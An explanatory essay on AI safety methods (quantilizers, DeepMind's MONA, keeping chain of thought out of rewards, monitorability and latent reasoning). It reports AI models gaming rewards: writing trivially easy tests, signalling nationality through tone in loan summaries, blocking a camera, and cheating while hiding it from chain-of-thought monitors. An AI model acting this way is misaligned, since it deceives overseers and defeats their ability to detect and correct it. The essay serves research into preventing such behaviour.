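A quantilizer can multiply the risk in its base distribution by up to $1/q$. If one base action in 1,000 leads to disaster, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ could choose a disastrous action every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is safe only if nearly all the apples are good. It raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected cost. It also warns that lowering $q$ will seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

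Another weak point is that staying close to the base model does not help when the proxy overrates an output the base model already produces often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy example of this. Under one method with a limited ability to change the model, the true reward still fell from 0.31 to about 0.04, while the proxy score reached 0.87.

The obvious base for a modern system is a language model trained to predict what people write or do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this may not be safe enough. In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that is unsure what a trusted person would do has to give some probability to things the person would never do, and a capable system can choose these with little penalty. They prove that a KL limit becomes unreliable for advanced systems when the base is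 an idealised predictor of this kind. They acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found some evidence for it in a language model they trained.

Quantilization may also be lost when a quantilizer improves itself or builds other systems. Yudkowsky wanted safety properties that survive every rewrite, but *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI's reply about delegation covers this only if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That would be a poor assumption if the distribution were based on what a group of AI researchers would do, since building powerful optimisers is part of their job.

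### Many actions in a row

The bound $1/q$ applies to one choice, but a system that works for days makes thousands of them. If each choice has a separate risk of at most 1 in 100,000, the total risk over 1,000 choices can reach 1%.

A quantilizer's guarantee is weaker for disasters that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires six particular actions in a row, each of which might look ordinary, and the base produces this sequence one time in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can make each step ten times as likely, so the whole sequence can become $10^6$ times as likely, and the guarantee no longer rules out even a certain disaster.

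A designer can avoid this multiplication by applying the quantilizer once to a whole plan, so that the complete sequence is at most $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution. The base distribution then has to produce whole plans that are good enough to use, and the system has less freedom to react to events as it carries out the plan. The designer can also limit how far ahead the system plans.

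### Actions the base would never produce

A quantilizer cannot choose an action that the base gives zero probability, and it will rarely find one that the base makes extremely unlikely. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a base that imitates a good human. A single sample from it is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many samples makes both more likely.

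Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that a system can be both safe and useful. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and receives rewards for few outages and for passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, so it could do little harm, whereas a superintelligent one could find extreme ways to raise its score. Under their conditions, limiting capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

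Whether a quantilizer has such a middle setting depends on how rare useful actions are compared with dangerous ones. If a good plan turns up once in 100 samples and a disastrous one once in a million, a designer can take the best of a few hundred samples and keep the risk below one in 1,000. But a scientific breakthrough that the base would produce once in a billion samples takes about a billion samples to find. Those samples would probably also include about 1,000 disastrous plans, and the system would choose which plan to carry out using only the flawed score.

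## Giving up long-horizon rewards: MONA

A quantilizer gives weaker protection against disasters that take several steps, because each step may look ordinary. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose changing how training rewards such sequences. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how promising the step looks, but not for what happens later. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another AI model.

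### How training credits an early step

In a long task, much of the reward often comes at the end, and the training algorithm has to determine which earlier steps helped earn it, a problem called credit assignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. If a chess program wins on move 40, training also makes move 12 more likely, although that move earned nothing at the time. Over many games, useless moves appear in losses about as often as in wins, so their credit averages out.

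This lets a system discover plans that nobody taught it. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played what is now known as move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so any plan that wins is good, however strange it looks. But when the reward is only a proxy for what people want, a strange plan with a high score might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the scoring, and overseers may not be able to tell which.

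Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating is an example of the first. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps that earn a high total reward only in combination, such as disabling a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have caught. They consider this kind harder to detect, because early steps can undermine later evaluations or lead to situations that no human has experienced. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward after they notice bad behaviour, so they can't fix hacks that go undetected this way.

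### The term that MONA removes

Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$ and $a$ an action the system could take there. The two methods train it to choose as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:} \quad & \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + E\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big) \\
\text{MONA:} \quad & \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA keeps the immediate reward, written $r^I$, but replaces the expected sum of future rewards with the overseer's approval, $r^A$.

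In one of DeepMind's experiments, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The tests can earn up to 0.1, and the code can earn up to 1, depending on how many tests it passes. Suppose, with invented scores, that careful tests earn 0.10 but the code passes only 60% of them, while very easy tests earn 0.09 and the code passes them all. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 0.70 for the careful tests and 1.09 for the easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests themselves, 0.10 against 0.09, so it favours the careful ones.

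To train a system this way, developers let it attempt the whole task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and update the weights as usual. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive from training to influence any later situation or reward. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a step look better than it is.

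A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer approves steps that seem likely to be useful later. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the plans people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other researchers try to expand that area by giving overseers better tools, whereas MONA removes the agent's incentive to pursue plans outside it.

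### Earlier work on rewarding steps

Researchers had already compared rewarding steps with rewarding outcomes, mainly to get better answers to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each line of working. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried both on school-level word problems. The two approaches gave similar rates of wrong answers, but models trained only on outcomes were more likely to reach a right answer through faulty working. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems, training one scoring model on final answers and another on people's ratings of individual steps. The model trained on steps was better at picking correct solutions out of many attempts.

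Scoring every step doesn't by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking. If later rewards still count towards earlier steps, the system learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score, possibly by a route the overseer would reject. A designer therefore has to decide separately what to score and whether later rewards count towards earlier steps. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used the same feedback for ordinary training and MONA, and changed only how far back rewards counted.

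Before the paper appeared, safety researchers had discussed a purer form of process supervision, with no rewards passed back. When a commenter on the blog post pointed out the resemblance, a team member agreed that it was the same idea and traced it to Paul Christiano, who had proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014.

### Writing tests and then code

The test-writing experiment represents a future in which overseers depend on an AI system to help evaluate its own work. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. A fixed copy of the same model graded the agent's tests for validity and correctness, but the researchers didn't instruct it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted the agent to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during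 training.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivially easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests that it never saw. The MONA agent earned a lower reward but did better on those tests. Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced the strategy. Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times and present the scores as curves, without stating final values.

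Filan (2025), who interviewed co-author David Lindner on a podcast, questioned how much of this result was due to MONA. If the grader scored easy and careful tests equally, MONA would favour neither, and the outcome would depend on which tests the model already tended to write. Lindner replied that the grader probably had a slight preference for more comprehensive tests, as a human would. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore seems to need an overseer who rates the preparation for a hack slightly lower than honest work, though the overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack.

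### Reviewing loan applications

In the second experiment, Gemini summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and another model penalised any reference to it in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

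The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, which it could do only by using nationality, yet its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality barely affected its score. Each result comes from five training runs.

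In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through tone, so it probably did not learn to be indirect from the penalty. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

### Pushing blocks in a grid world

The third task allowed longer sequences of actions. An agent on a four-by-four grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers wanted it to push in one box. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera's view could score twice. The approval was calculated from how well a correctly behaving agent would do from each position.

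Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used data released by DeepMind to report how often trained neural networks did each thing:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and further training with MONA removed this behavior.

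The grid world experiments also included intermediate settings, in which training looks ahead a few steps. Longer horizons generally made the agent better at the task but also made camera-blocking more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know how many steps a hack would take therefore has to set the horizon conservatively.

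The researchers built a flaw into each of the three tasks for agents to exploit, and still had to work hard to make reward hacking appear at all. They also built a fourth task, a series of auctions between two agents, but left it out of the main results because ordinary training never settled on the collusion they had expected. The experiments provide much less evidence about how MONA would perform on ordinary work with a sound reward.

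### The good plans that MONA gives up

An ordinary agent can learn an excellent plan that nobody understands if the plan earns a high reward, but a MONA agent gets no credit for the early steps of such a plan unless the overseer can see their value. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure. Human experts did not dismiss the move once they had seen it. Some openings found by AI systems look bad at first, but players can often see the point after following them for about ten moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who studies each step for longer should therefore reject fewer good plans. Filan suggested measuring the loss in capability by training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and seeing how much better than the amateur it became.

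Lindner expects MONA agents to become significantly better than humans, because people can often recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. For example, he said that students he supervises sometimes propose research that he finds excellent but would not have thought of. But he did not claim that MONA could match the best result of ordinary training with a well-specified reward.

The loss depends on how good the overseer's approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true future value of each step under the best possible plan, MONA loses nothing. If the approval equals the value that a human expert would go on to achieve after each step, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward, while an agent that copied the expert would only match the expert's performance.

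Small errors in approval can add up. Suppose the overseer's estimate of future value is never wrong by more than $\delta$. The agent might pick an action that the overseer overrates by $\delta$ over one that the overseer underrates by $\delta$, and lose up to $2\delta$. Over $T$ steps the loss can reach $2\delta T$. In the grid world, an error of 0.01 over 50 steps could reduce the return by as much as a full point, which is the value of one box. An overseer who undervalues every option by the same amount causes no loss, because the agent's choice depends only on how the options compare.

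Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of poor judgement by adding random noise to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do well, although even with heavy noise some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

Part of the apparent loss may not be real. In the test-writing experiment, the MONA agent gave up reward that the ordinary agent had earned with useless code, so its real performance did not suffer. The alignment tax is real when the reward is accurate and the overseer's judgement is less reliable.

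### Why approval must not depend on results

Trying to improve approval by checking what actually happens after a step brings back the problem. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the fixed model to make the rewarded decision.

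Approval can depend on results to different degrees. At the cautious end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, which rules out plans that the agent could complete but the overseer could not. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be, assuming the agent carries on. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, but the traders might predict that a loan summary will lead to a high score without revealing that the score depends on nationality. At the far end, the overseer runs the whole task and rewards each step according to the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

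Filan described the dangerous case as one where the overseer correctly predicts a good-looking result but misses how the agent will get it. An overseer who knows less, and doesn't see that a step leads to a high reward, won't approve it for that reason. One who knows more, and sees the whole bad plan, will reject it. In Filan's example, an AI system sets up a company structure that seems likely to be very profitable, and the overseer approves it without realising that the profits depend on something shady. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it less likely than either of the safe cases.

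### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the test-writing task, some agents wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, which the researchers discouraged by penalizing long code. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful, but this depends on the size of a step, since an agent can do a great deal in a step that covers a week of work. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage. A very capable system might therefore need very short steps.

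MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model may have picked up goals elsewhere in its training and could pursue them over many steps, even though MONA never rewards this. A harmful plan might also happen to consist of steps that each look best to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They thought the losses from MONA were not yet justified, and that developers could still catch reward hacking by monitoring for it and correcting the reward. However, training against a weak monitor can teach a system to evade it.

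### Follow-up work and use

Farquhar and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Independent evidence is still scarce. Heath, an independent researcher, confirmed the grid-world contrast using DeepMind's released data rather than a full new training run. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

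That result is hard to interpret. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The learned approval also included a model trained to recognise camera-blocking, so the experiment did not test MONA's main promise, to prevent hacks that the overseer cannot detect.

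There appears to be no public report of any developer using MONA to train a production model. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the researchers wrote that the core team had moved on to other things and hoped others would continue the work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe MONA in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as research their DeepMind team has explored. They mention production uses for some of the team's other work, including monitoring systems for AI agents used inside Google, but not for MONA.

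## Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

MONA limits which results can count towards the reward for a step. The large laboratories have adopted a simpler restraint. They do not base the reward on what a model writes in its chain of thought, even when it includes a plan to cheat.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that when models exploit a flaw in their reward, their reasoning often contains phrases that reveal it, such as "Let's hack". A second model can look for these phrases, so subtracting points whenever one appears seems like an easy way to train the cheating away.

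A model penalised for mentioning cheating in its chain of thought can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests, honest work passes 40% of the time, and rewriting the tests always works. With a penalty of 0.8 for reasoning that mentions the rewrite, honest work earns 0.4 on average and open cheating earns 0.2. But a model that rewrites the tests without mentioning it still earns the full point. If the model ever tries this during training, the reward will favour it over honest work, and the cheating will continue without appearing in the chain of thought.

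*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, in experiments, penalising bad reasoning during reinforcement learning leads to models that hack the reward while writing reasoning that looks harmless. If a developer leaves the reasoning out of the reward, the model still cheats, but the developer can see the cheating and repair the task that rewarded it.

### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

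Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward is worthwhile only if the text reveals something about what the model is doing. In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak, Balesni and 39 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain why it often does.

A transformer's layers limit how much it can compute before each token, so it has to carry out any sufficiently long series of dependent steps partly in text. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

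Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. On easier tasks, a model may write out its plans without needing to, and training can change that habit. Even on hard tasks, a model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part inside its layers. It is also not certain that the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

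Anthropic tested one part of this argument in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, so the exact wording probably did not contain hidden information. Anthropic still has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete account. It claims only that if a topic is missing from the text, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it.

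Korbak and colleagues describe several ways developers could lose this source of evidence. With enough outcome-based training, the chain of thought may drift away from readable English. Developers may also train it directly, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, training the answer to please people may indirectly make the reasoning more presentable too. Finally, developers could adopt architectures built for latent reasoning.

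The paper recommends that developers create tests of monitorability, which is how reliably an observer can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also recommends that they publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany new models) and consider them when deciding what to train or release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training.

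OpenAI has done some of this. On its alignment blog, OpenAI announced that it was releasing data and code for its monitorability tests and had added results to the system cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

### What the laboratories say they do

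In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. One of its guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This rule is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitoring. OpenAI says the guidelines are early and that it expects to revise them.

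In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that, as before, it had not trained on the model's chain of thought. The April 2026 Mythos Preview report gives two exceptions. Filters that could read the reasoning had selected some of the example transcripts used in training, and a technical error had exposed reasoning to the code that computes rewards.

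When Anthropic's monitors detect reward hacking, the company tries to repair the faulty reward or task rather than train the model directly against the monitor. This avoids giving the model an obvious incentive to hide the hacking, but Korbak and colleagues warn of a slower effect. If developers keep repairing the flaws revealed in the chain of thought, the hacks that survive over many training runs may be those that don't appear there.

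Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argued in 2026 that reasoning text is valuable because training has shaped it to help reach the answer rather than to look a particular way. Their argument supports keeping the chain of thought out of the reward, but it is not a company commitment.

### When graders saw the reasoning by mistake

The rule is easy to break by accident. A technical error at Anthropic let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

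Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases in which the chain of thought (CoT) was exposed to the reward. A separate error with Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

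Redwood speculates that a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the larger error, and a couple of person-weeks enough to build a process for catching such errors before training. It suggests looking at exactly what the reward code received in 100 random samples. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that the sample includes none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. If 0.01% are faulty, that chance is 99%. An automated test could cover far more episodes by changing only the reasoning in each one and checking whether the reward changes.

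The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. But in May 2026, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the reasoning of some recent OpenAI models too. They discovered this by building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's case that the accidental grading did little harm. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. The grader's access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected.

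Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI but pointed out what these checks could miss. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, training could teach the model to leave out these remarks and change nothing else. The monitorability score would then stay the same. The average effect on the grader's scores would be too small to detect, but frontier training runs are so large that even very weak pressure might matter. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed this kind of remark. Monitors would probably still catch such a model when it tried to do damage, but researchers would have lost an early sign that its goals were wrong.

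Redwood also argued that activists and company staff should not focus too much on accidental grading of the chain of thought, because other influences on it may be stronger. New models learn partly from the output of older ones and may inherit their habit of leaving things out. Training on answers can also affect the written reasoning.

### Cheating that never reaches the text

Even a laboratory that never shows the reasoning to a grader can end up with a model that cheats without mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with rewards that depended only on the final output. They made a correct and a faulty version of the reward for each of three tasks:

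- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward paid only for answers that exceeded it.
- In the judging task, the model scored two answers that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- In the coding task, the faulty reward paid only for programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

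Yan and Hewitt trained three openly available models on each version. They gave a monitoring model the reasoning without the answer and asked it whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task. Models trained on the faulty rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct ones. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Some answers were three times as long as the word limit, although the reasoning had mostly been about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code".

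Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about its prompt, while training shapes its output to fit the reward. A stronger monitor helped only a little, because it cannot find information that is not in the text.

They also tried a remedy that doesn't require the developer to know about the flaw. A language model looks at outputs from the first training run, along with their rewards, and proposes descriptions of what earns a high reward. The developer keeps the description that most improves an untrained model's score, then repeats the training with it in half of the prompts. The model learns to produce the same reasoning when the description is absent. The reward still depends only on the output.

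One of their measures multiplies the share of outputs the monitor flags from models trained on the faulty reward by the share it leaves alone from models trained on the correct one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Task | Hack rate before the remedy | Monitor's score before | Monitor's score after |
|---|---|---|---|
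| Length | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The average rose from 0.17 to 0.59. On a stricter measure, which counts a flag as correct only if that output is a hack, it rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The models still hacked 79% of the time, but many now wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the judging task. The inferred description might be more useful than the retraining, since a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini regardless of quality can correct it.

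These experiments probably understate how well monitoring would work in practice. A monitor that could see the answers would have caught the first hack by counting words. The hacks also seem to need little reasoning, so the argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text doesn't apply to them. Still, the experiments show that a model can stop revealing what it is doing even when no grader reads its reasoning.

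The evidence from larger models is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of frontier models at the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to change its chain of thought on demand. The study relies on indirect measures, but it predicts that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that some safety researchers already think GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

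### The case for rewarding reasoning

OpenAI took a different view in 2023, when it published Lightman and colleagues' work on rewarding each step of a model's mathematical reasoning. It argued that the method was safer as well as more accurate, because it directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people approve of.

That argument is still reasonable where people can check each step and the model has little reason to hide anything. A wrong line of algebra is wrong however the model presents it, but a model can carry out a plan to cheat without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues themselves think some forms of step-by-step supervision might substantially improve alignment, and they warn against protecting today's reasoning text unconditionally. They would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

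Other researchers want to reward openness itself. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing the reasoning $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$:

$$I(C;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid C)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the same measure of spread that Burden and Hernández-Orallo used for an agent's movements. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models that had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. However, mutual information does not guarantee readable text. A private code that predicted the output perfectly would score as well as plain English, so researchers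 have to test separately whether people and other models can understand the chain of thought.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes a more direct approach, in which a monitor reads the model's reasoning and predicts whether the answer will show a target behaviour, such as deliberately answering a question wrongly. The model earns 4 points if the monitor correctly predicts the behaviour, loses 2 if the monitor is wrong, and earns nothing if the monitor correctly predicts that the behaviour will be absent. The model therefore earns more for openly showing the behaviour than for openly avoiding it. The paper warns that this reward does not guarantee that the model will keep its general accuracy.

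To settle the question, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such rewards, on a scale close to that of frontier training. They would need to plant flaws in the tasks that the training signal does not cover, and use monitors that played no part in training. The quantity to compare is the rate of undetected misbehaviour:

$$\text{undetected rate} = \text{rate of misbehaviour} \times (1 - \text{share detected})$$

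Before Yan and Hewitt's remedy, 87% of outputs were hacks on average and the monitor missed 82% of them, so roughly 71% of outputs were undetected hacks. Afterwards, 79% were hacks and the monitor missed 15% of them, which reduced the figure to roughly 12%. If rewarding informative reasoning produced a similar fall in large models, and the fall lasted through further outcome-based training, the case for keeping all rewards away from the chain of thought would be much weaker. If misbehaviour became rarer in the chain of thought but not in the outputs, the current practice would be right.

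### What developers give up

A developer who keeps a model's reasoning out of the reward gives up a direct way to improve that reasoning. Correct answers often come with invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found this even in grade-school mathematics, and more often on the harder problems. Outcome-based training rewards these answers as much as well-reasoned ones. The developer also cannot reward shorter reasoning to save computing power, or let a grader read the reasoning to catch cheating that the output does not reveal.

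The developer also loses a simple way to keep offensive or embarrassing text out of the reasoning, which matters most if customers can read it. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show the chain of thought to users, who could then report problems. They decided against it because they feared that legal and reputational worries would push companies into training models to write reasoning that looks safe. A company can avoid this pressure by showing users a summary instead, but outsiders then have to rely on the company to report what the original text contains.

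## Keeping the reasoning in text: recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Keeping graders away from the chain of thought protects it only while the model still reasons there. A developer can change the architecture so that the model does more of its reasoning in vectors, before it writes any text. Declining to do this is a separate kind of restraint, and in September 2026 several safety researchers objected that OpenAI seemed to have abandoned that restraint in building GPT-6 Astra.

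### Why text is a bottleneck

To write a token, a model picks one item from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 items, the choice carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

The internal vector behind that choice might hold 8,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 128,000 bits, about 7,700 times as many as the choice itself. A network does not use all of that capacity, so the ratio exaggerates the loss. But a vector can give 60% weight to one approach and 40% to another, while the text has to continue with one of them.

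The model keeps its vectors after it writes a token, and its attention steps can read them later, but only to pass information up the stack of layers. Layer 50 can use what layer 49 produced for any earlier token, while the bottom layer can use what the top layer computed only if the model wrote it down. Long chains of dependent steps therefore have to go through the text.

Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes to complete that processing, so it has to write nine intermediate notes that a monitor might catch. By the same arithmetic, a model with 200 layers needs five passes and writes four notes.

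### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth makes a model deeper without adding new layers. The model runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, and engineers also call this design a looped transformer. Suppose a model has four layers and runs the middle two three times. The data then pass through the layers in this order:

$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4$$

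That gives the model a depth of eight layers of processing. It still writes a token after every pass, as an ordinary eight-layer model would.

A looped layer is less useful than a new one because it reuses the same weights and adds no room for knowledge. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving a mathematician more time, and adding new layers to hiring a better mathematician. Its author asked Anthropic's model Fable to estimate the gain from doubling a model's depth each way, in generations such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fable's estimates were 0.03 generations with loops and about 0.25 with new layers. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, a developer who declined to loop would give up little capability.

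Looping is commercially attractive mainly because it lowers costs. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But every extra loop uses computing power, which limits the benefit. On a fixed budget, a model that uses more computing power per token can write fewer tokens.

### Reasoning that never returns to text

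In full latent reasoning, the model doesn't write out its steps but feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, as many times as the problem requires. A model with bounded looping has to produce some text after a fixed number of layers, whereas a latent reasoner could work through a whole problem and write only the answer.

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this in December 2024 with a method called Coconut. They started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the written steps with vectors, a few at a time, until the model reasoned without them. They compared it with the same model trained to reason in text:

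| Task | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% correct, 25 tokens | 34.1% correct, 8 tokens |
| Simple logic | 98.8% correct, 93 tokens | 99.8% correct, 9 tokens |
| Logic that needs planning | 77.5% correct, 49 tokens | 97.0% correct, 14 tokens |

Coconut needed between a tenth and a third as many steps, but it was less accurate at mathematics. It did best on the planning task, where a vector can represent several possible next steps at once.

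In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published a larger looped model with 3.5 billion weights. It had two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end, so with 32 loops its depth was 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Extra loops improved its results on reasoning tests, up to a computing load equal to that of an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights. The number of loops could vary, so the model could do more hidden work on harder problems. It still wrote its output in tokens.

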